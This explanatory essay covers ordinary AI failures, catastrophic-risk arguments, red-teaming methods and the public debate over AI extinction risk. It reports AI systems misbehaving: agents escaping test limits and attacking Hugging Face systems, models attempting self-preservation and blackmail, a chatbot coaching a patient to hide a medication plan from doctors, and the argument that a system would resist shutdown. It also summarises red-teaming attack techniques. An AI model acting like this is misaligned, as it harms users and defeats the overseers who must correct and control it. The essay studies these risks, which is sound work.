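# Ordinary AI Failures, Catastrophic AI Risks and What Red Teaming Can Show

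## What ordinary failures, catastrophic scenarios and red teaming are

AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. These harms range from a chatbot's wrong answer to the extinction of humanity, and researchers have argued for years about which end gets too much attention. Red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, is one of the main ways to find such harms early.

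In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs). If his account is right, this was an ordinary failure, meaning a harmful or wrong output or action of an AI system in everyday use. Ordinary failures also include false information, bias and bad advice to a person in crisis. They can have terrible outcomes, since "ordinary" refers only to the setting.

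A catastrophic scenario is a possible course of events in which AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own conduct. One example comes from the literature reviewed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). A small group wants to kill a great many people. A language model guides them through making a pathogen, cheap gene synthesis supplies the material, and the resulting disease is deadlier and spreads more easily than any in nature.

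Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It covers only human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Writers on both sides of the debate over these risks blur the terms. Swoboda and colleagues point to a 2023 overview by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who worry about these risks and use "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. They also point to Aidan Gomez, a critic of such worries, who switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

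### Timing, severity and evidence

Sorting AI harms into "near-term" and "speculative" ones, as people often do, mixes three questions: how soon a harm comes, how severe it is, and how good the evidence for it is. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) finds a similar problem with the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which stand for four different things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The first two both concern time, which leaves three questions for someone deciding what to work on.

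The answers can easily differ for a single case. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan. They allege that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, built a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, and that she then died. A death is as severe as harm to one person gets, and this one has already happened, but the evidence about the chatbot's part in it is still unsettled.

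Other harms are mild and well documented. Chatbots on company websites sometimes make up answers that sound like company policy, and courts have been holding the businesses responsible, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes. A mild harm can also be mostly a forecast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, note a worry that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will all fail in the same way at once, for which there is little evidence so far. Such a failure would be a nuisance if, for example, the agents of fifty companies misread the same invoice.

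Severity depends on both how badly each person is hurt and how many people are hurt. Wan's death ranks as high as possible on the first measure and low on the second. Much of the misunderstanding in this field seems to arise because some people use "severe" for harm that ruins one person's life, while others use it for a global catastrophe.

Mixing up the questions also produces bad rebuttals. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered a question about severity with data about timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Etzioni responded with survey data to argue that experts do not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had not based his argument on superhuman AI being imminent.

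The evidence for a risk can also change while the other two answers stay the same, so a description of a risk as "speculative" should be dated. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but based on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future systems. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed possible early warnings of loss of control from controlled experiments, including attempted self-preservation and blackmail. Real misconduct has also occurred. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

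### Two routes to catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues find two main pathways in the literature on how AI could cause human extinction, and the same two apply to lesser catastrophes.

One route to catastrophe is misuse or accident. The standard example is the pandemic scenario, which requires neither superhuman AI nor AI with aims of its own. In a 2022 demonstration that Swoboda and colleagues cite, researchers repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known weapons. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, though. The relevant measure for this route is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. An AI system provides little uplift if the attacker could have got just as far with a search engine and a textbook.

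The other route is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. The literature gives this one more space. It usually assumes an AI about as capable as a human across a wide range of tasks, or a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Condensed from Swoboda and colleagues' account, the standard argument has four steps:

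1. Goals are hard to specify. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat.
2. Many different goals share useful sub-goals. A system that someone has switched off achieves nothing, so staying on helps with almost any goal. So does having more resources, and so does keeping the goal itself unchanged. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
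3. Ability may grow fast. An AI that can improve its own intelligence could become better at improving it, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965.
4. Correction may then be resisted. When people see the system doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goal, step 2 gives it a reason to prevent them and step 3 may have given it the means.

If all four hold and the system is already a superintelligence, people probably cannot regain control.

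One example of step 1 is an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is arguably worse than Midas's problem, because the researchers rewarded the right thing and the agent still learned something else.

Step 2 is a claim about what would be useful to a system that pursues a goal consistently. Whether any particular system does so is a separate question. The speed in step 3 also matters a lot, because slow growth would give people many chances to notice a fault and fix it while they still could.

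The experts who find such outcomes implausible mostly dispute the later steps. Bengio and colleagues report that some doubt AI will ever develop the necessary abilities, and that others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They add that people must also deploy the system somewhere it can do damage, a condition the four steps leave out. An AI with permission to run code on cloud servers and move money could do more damage than the same AI in a locked-down test environment.

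The two routes can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control. Misalignment can also cause ordinary failures. Bengio and colleagues apply the word to an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user, though nobody had intended it to. The threats had no serious consequences, so by the definitions above this was an ordinary failure with the same kind of cause as the catastrophic scenario. It is unclear, as they acknowledge, whether such episodes foreshadow worse ones.

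### Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, in order to find harms before or after release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Its job was to think like the opponent and find weaknesses in the plan before the opponent did.

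Computer security specialists adopted the idea. The US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to attack classified systems and report the weaknesses, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

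With language models, red teaming widened to look for bad answers as well as break-ins. Microsoft had already met this problem in 2016, when it took its chatbot Tay offline after users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company admitted to a "critical oversight". Two studies from 2022 looked for such oversights on a large scale.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used people to do the red teaming. The AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. After each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). This produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained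 on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. Models that drafted sixteen replies and kept only the least harmful were the hardest to attack at any size, but they tended to achieve this by being evasive. Two facts matter for interpreting the results: the researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful", and about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

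In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot built by the AI company DeepMind. A classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and with its most aggressive version, the classifier flagged more than 40%. But that version mostly repeated one trick, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

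Both studies found ordinary failures, such as offensive language, unethical suggestions and leaked personal data. Teams have since used red teaming for catastrophic scenarios as well, including threats to national security. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) thought this definition was too vague to build rules on. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they compared six exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or what to disclose afterwards.

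Red teaming's military origins make people picture an attacker, which is a drawback when studying ordinary failures. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that this leads people to neglect harms that arise without a hostile user. The Florida pastor, for example, says he was asking for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues address this neglect by having testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, which seems clearly right.

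### How red teaming differs from other checks

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks given to every system in the same form so that the scores are comparable. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, point out that most benchmarks for generative AI use single questions with single answers, so they don't measure how people interpret the answers and act on them. A red team could instead play a devout man with chest pain who would rather pray than go to hospital, and keep the conversation going for an hour. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that someone has already thought of.

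In practice, the line between red teaming and benchmarking is blurry. Once a red team saves its best attacks and runs them on every new model, it has made a benchmark. Red teams also borrow existing sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, which Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list as widely used.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as a process in which outside experts with access to non-public information evaluate a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its safety claims. An auditor of the medical chatbot would check whether the company runs the tests it says it runs. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that staff who mistake a red team for an audit may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

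Monitoring in use means watching the system while real people rely on it. It can show how often a failure occurs in practice, which a red team cannot do because it chooses its prompts to provoke failures. However, monitoring detects bad advice only after someone has received it.

### Attack success rate and the evaluator

Red teams usually sum up their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced a harmful result:

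attack success rate = attempts judged harmful ÷ all attempts

If a team makes 200 attempts and the evaluator counts 30 as harmful, the attack success rate is 15%. The evaluator can be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. Classifiers were the evaluators in 39 papers, language models in 35 and human annotators in only 13, with some papers using more than one kind.

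The fraction depends on which questions are asked and how the answers are judged. Perez and colleagues got 3.7% and over 40% from the same chatbot by changing the questions. In an example from Wan and colleagues, someone asks a model for fake news and gets a joke headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, with a remark that the story is untrue. A check against a list of refusal phrases finds no match and counts the attack as successful. A human reader may well decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone. Classifiers can also disagree, depending on whether misinformation is among the harms they cover.

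A percentage means little unless readers know what the testers asked and who judged the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, are based on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

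## Who says the public discussion is out of proportion, and why

The argument over proportion took its current shape in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak more freely about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded in mid-May that people should recognise when science fiction is presented as science and deal with today's problems. Two weeks later, many more famous people joined the warnings.

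### The 2023 statement and its critics

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction* that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta had.

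The organisers of the AI extinction statement thought catastrophe was getting too little discussion. They explained in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and wanted governments to confront the threat of extinction as well.

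Nature published a prominent reply in June, the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. The image of an all-powerful machine pushes nations to race to develop one, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Doomsday talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial said the coming UK summit on AI should include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them.

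They spent much less effort on whether the danger is real. An economics blogger complained in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that they had dismissed it without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called the editorial a serious failure of judgement because the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong. Mistaken worry would waste some attention, but if Nature is mistaken and governments listen to it, the loss could be permanent. This criticism of the editorial seems fair, though it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

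The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender were among the sharpest critics that year. They wanted the discussion to start with existing systems, the companies that build them and the people they hurt.

### September to November 2026

The dispute intensified again after OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

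Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

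Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making it pursue the aims people intend.

The heads of the companies joined the discussion on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months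 using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). His three-step plan is to place outside evaluators inside each company, have companies in democracies coordinate, and try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay's direction by that evening, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI would not list its shares this year because it had too much safety work to do. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

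Critics responded two days later, on 14 September. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the executives' beliefs hardly matter, because talk of existential risk is a convenient way for them to avoid harms that everyone already knows about. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but criticized Hubinger's number and the journalists who repeated it without asking where it came from.

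Branko Marcetic followed on 24 September with *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) in Jacobin. He does not deny that future AI could be dangerous. His lead example is a US military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot made up components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces had launched planes before officials noticed the mistake. This ordinary failure, a false statement in a report, might have started a war between two nuclear powers, which makes it hard to place in a division of AI risks into small present ones and large future ones.

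Public worry rose quickly. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a survey of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September, in which 64% of respondents saw at least a fair chance that advanced AI would one day put human survival at risk. 80% thought AI would eliminate many jobs in the next five to ten years. Critics have accused the pollster, Blue Rose Research, of asking leading questions about AI, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

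Then in November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

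### Four complaints

People who call all this out of proportion are making at least four complaints, often in the same paragraph:

- The scenarios are implausible.
- Talking about them serves the companies' interests.
- They take attention from people whom AI is already hurting.
- They hand the subject to a narrow group.

A critic can hold any one of these views without the others. Lennard's complaint about convenience would still apply if extinction were proven likely, and someone who predicts catastrophe sincerely, politely and with nothing to gain could still be wrong. Ball rejects the idea that the warnings are purely cynical marketing but still finds them harmful.

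### Are the scenarios implausible?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument that the public discussion is out of proportion. It responds to the 2023 statement and identifies three ways one species drives another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. The paper argues that AI does not currently compete with people for resources, because it depends on them to mine the metals, run the power plants, make the chips and lay the cables. An AI that killed everyone would therefore cut off its own supplies, unless the whole economy already ran without human labour. That would take robots as well as software, and robotics develops much more slowly. Each big step towards such an economy would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

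This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but a much weaker one against lesser catastrophes. Amodei's botnet, for example, would not need robots. Richards and colleagues themselves accept that misuse of an AI well short of superintelligence could cause massive death, and they think a flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system is more likely to kill people than a brilliant one.

Checkpoints also help only if someone is watching them. Drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Ball explains that the Hugging Face breach was possible because safeguards were off and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He writes that the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. He concludes that the AI was never out of control, but the breach is also an example of people missing a checkpoint.

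Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that the companies are many key innovations away from one. Since he wrote that, an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Proving theorems is only one domain, and Mills reports that even the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but it is getting harder to be confident that superintelligence is far off.

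Franzen is calm for a different reason. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. He may be right, but the standard argument for misalignment starts from the possibility that a very capable system has the wrong goals, and he would need to explain why greater capability would correct them.

Ball says Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air", which is a reasonable complaint about a number that came without a calculation. Müller and Spielkamp make the same point more generally in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Unlike a probability for a coin, which comes from repeated tosses, a probability for human-level AI comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, and putting those opinions in numbers makes them look more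 solid than they are.

However, the lack of a measured frequency doesn't make the true probability low. People who think the chance is negligible are also judging something unprecedented, usually without giving a number that others could challenge. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", so the view is not limited to one Anthropic employee, but Hinton's comment is also an opinion rather than a measurement.

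Richards and colleagues compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty for disbelief makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence. An infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs any finite consideration. The comparison works against people who rely on infinities, but Hubinger doesn't need to. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of losing all of them amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million. The probability is the weak point, and Ball was right to ask about it.

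Another argument for disbelieving the warnings is that the people giving them don't act as if they mean them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who signed the statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. One answer, from Coxon's account of his colleagues, is that a company that believes in the danger may also believe that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. That can be a self-serving excuse, but it is consistent with believing in the danger. Many signatories could also have been worried about systems some years away, which would make an immediate shutdown less urgent.

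### What a company gains and loses by calling its product dangerous

Critics have suggested several ways a company could benefit from warning that its own product might kill everyone. Ball thinks alarm can become a form of salesmanship, since a technology able to destroy civilisation must be very powerful. Talk of a model that has "gone rogue" can also make a company's carelessness sound like a natural event. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

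Müller and Spielkamp argue that worrying about extinction costs an AI company nothing in the near term, because its profits are fine if AI remains controllable and irrelevant if it doesn't and everyone dies. A rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots, for example, could start costing the company money next quarter.

Amodei's own essay gives some support to the suspicion. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leading ones keep their lead. Mandatory outside evaluation might also be easier for a large company than for a start-up, depending on which companies the rules cover.

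Talk of extinction hurts AI companies more than this argument assumes. Altman postponed a share listing. AI stocks fell during the September alarm, as Lennard herself mentions. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which an AI company would be unlikely to want. Altman has acknowledged that monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. The claim that companies lose nothing by talking about extinction was more convincing when executives were signing one-sentence statements, before they proposed slowing their own products.

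Sacks ended with a useful challenge for the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, if they mean what they say. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with badges and laptops. But Anthropic has also gone ahead with its own share listing, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

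The critics think the profit motive makes companies exaggerate the danger, while some employees fear it makes executives underrate it. Both effects could be real, at different times or in different companies. But because the profit motive could explain either too much alarm or too little, it isn't much help in deciding which is happening.

A motive cannot settle whether a claim is true. If commercial interest refuted a claim, it would refute the optimists too, since Zuckerberg resists a slowdown and Meta also sells AI. But a motive can make someone's word less reliable as evidence. Readers who distrust Amodei for this reason can look for evidence that doesn't depend on his word, such as incidents at other companies and tests by outsiders. They could also give more weight to people who gain little from the warning, such as Hinton and Coxon, who both left their jobs, and Mills's sources, who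 got no publicity for speaking.

### Do they take attention from present victims?

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. Marcetic says that people fixated on hypothetical superintelligent agents are forgetting the damage AI already does in war and education. Ball's list of neglected dangers includes fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

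Richards and colleagues explain how the distraction might work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Calling something a global priority implies that other things should come after it. They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind could interfere with other rules. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and easier for a few companies to dominate. This conflict between rules would exist even if attention were unlimited.

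Others think work on one concern can help with the other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) wanted people to discuss both and suggested that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Richards and colleagues partly agree, and support some research on existential risk because work on detecting manipulative AI, for instance, would be useful right away.

The amount of money going into AI safety makes the distraction claim somewhat plausible. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. But this does not show that work on discrimination or labour rights lost money, since the donors might never have funded it. Researchers have begun to use survey experiments to test whether alarm about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms.

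### Who gets to speak

Nature's complaint that a homogeneous group dominates the discussion has lasted better than its advice to stop talking about AI doomsday. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists likewise accuse industry leaders of monopolising the discussion. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) goes further, arguing that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. It quotes Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She objects that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world.

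This criticism has some merit. Training a language model does not make anyone an expert on how power grids fail, how pandemics spread or how a data centre affects a town. ABC News lists the names of the people in a group photograph from the UK summit in November 2023. Of the sixteen people standing behind the political leaders, ten came from technology companies. One, Amba Kak, came from the AI Now Institute, which had reposted Nature's editorial. The photograph gives only a rough idea of who attended, but it seems to fit the problem the editorial writers had described.

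Müller and Spielkamp trace influence inside government as well. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp also worry that treating superintelligence as inevitable, and focusing only on the technical problem of aligning it, leaves out the question of whether people want it.

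The best reply is that public debate would be worse informed if it discounted the testimony of company staff, because only they can say what an unreleased model did. People outside the companies are alarmed too, and more than 100 AI professors signed the 2023 statement. These points support adding people to the discussion, as Nature asked, and are a poor reason to keep anyone out.

This is also where the two sides come closest to agreeing. Coxon said that private companies should not make the decision alone, and Amodei writes that society must have a say. But the first step he proposes would put a technical organisation such as METR, which evaluates AI models, inside the companies. That could catch safety failures, but it wouldn't by itself give a say to a worker who lost a job or a family living beside a data centre.

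### Those who reject the choice

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch say they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously but object to superintelligence crowding out everything else. They would start with rights and accountability by assessing what a system does to people's fundamental rights, investigating discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI, and testing whether chatbots mislead voters. They argue that this work also prepares for the future, because human rights abuses can weaken a democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to cooperate with others, and countries that cannot cooperate will handle an existential threat badly.

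They mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They say that once someone counts endless future generations, even a 1% chance of affecting those generations outweighs any present injustice, which makes real dialogue impossible. This is a serious objection to that way of counting, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger's ten-year estimate. That estimate concerns people who are mostly alive now, so someone can be alarmed by it without holding any view about the far future.

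Newport also rejects the choice, but for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but still wants intervention against the companies, because people who believe they are racing to decide humanity's fate care less about the damage they do. He sees the Hugging Face attack as a product of that belief. A regulator could respond to both his diagnosis and Amodei's with some of the same rules, such as stricter containment of experimental agents, without deciding which man is right about the future.

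Some people who worry about catastrophe also dislike how others talk about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and calling for extreme action that the evidence did not justify. He thought a backlash had been inevitable. Eight months later, critics were attacking his own forecast about the internet, among other things.

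Catastrophe may still get too little discussion. The organisers of the 2023 statement had a good case for this when people were embarrassed to raise the subject, but a general lack of attention became much harder to claim after 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. The public may lack detail, though. Most of what it knows about the strongest unreleased models comes from company announcements and anonymous employees, several of whom think their own executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are.

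## Testing whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction claim is easier to check than the other complaints because it implies that talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms, foundations spend less on them, or legislatures do less about them.

The hard part is knowing what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. If fourteen states passed laws on chatbots in a year full of talk about extinction, someone who believes in crowding out could say that a quieter year would have brought twenty, and a count of laws alone couldn't refute that. Counts are still useful because a large crowding-out effect should produce signs, such as a fall in work on present harms when alarm about catastrophe rises. Each time someone looks for such a sign and doesn't find it, a large effect becomes less plausible.

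### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Tech executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
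4. Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

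Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, according to figures they cite from 2024, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a newer example, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus. The company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to list risks in a prospectus, so the warning is poor evidence that talk of catastrophe attracts investment.

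AI executives are prominent in the debate, but far from alone. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions about their industries, usually by playing down risks. Power and money probably explain the prominence of AI executives better than the topic of catastrophic risk does. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms.

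Later events have weakened the evidence on the third and fourth effects. To show that companies do talk about present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That was a fair example then, but Amodei's essay and the executives' replies in September 2026 make it hard to deny that companies often frame the discussion around future risks. On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, but California has since enacted a law on the most powerful models.

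The second premise assumes that the amount of attention is fixed, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data is a priority on some views of present harm but may be useless on some views of existential risk, so an engineer with one free week has to choose which problem to work on. Their paper makes a good case that nobody has shown that talk of catastrophe distracts much from present harms, though it may still distract a little.

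One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check whether the paper's examples are representative, which is easy because most of them are public statements and laws.

The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest way a distraction could work, which is that reading about extinction might make people care less about bias or job losses.

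### Three experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this possibility with three survey experiments on 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The two political scientists preregistered the experiments, writing down their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June.

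In each study, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be equally dramatic for all three groups.

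Participants then rated the risks. In Study 1 they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

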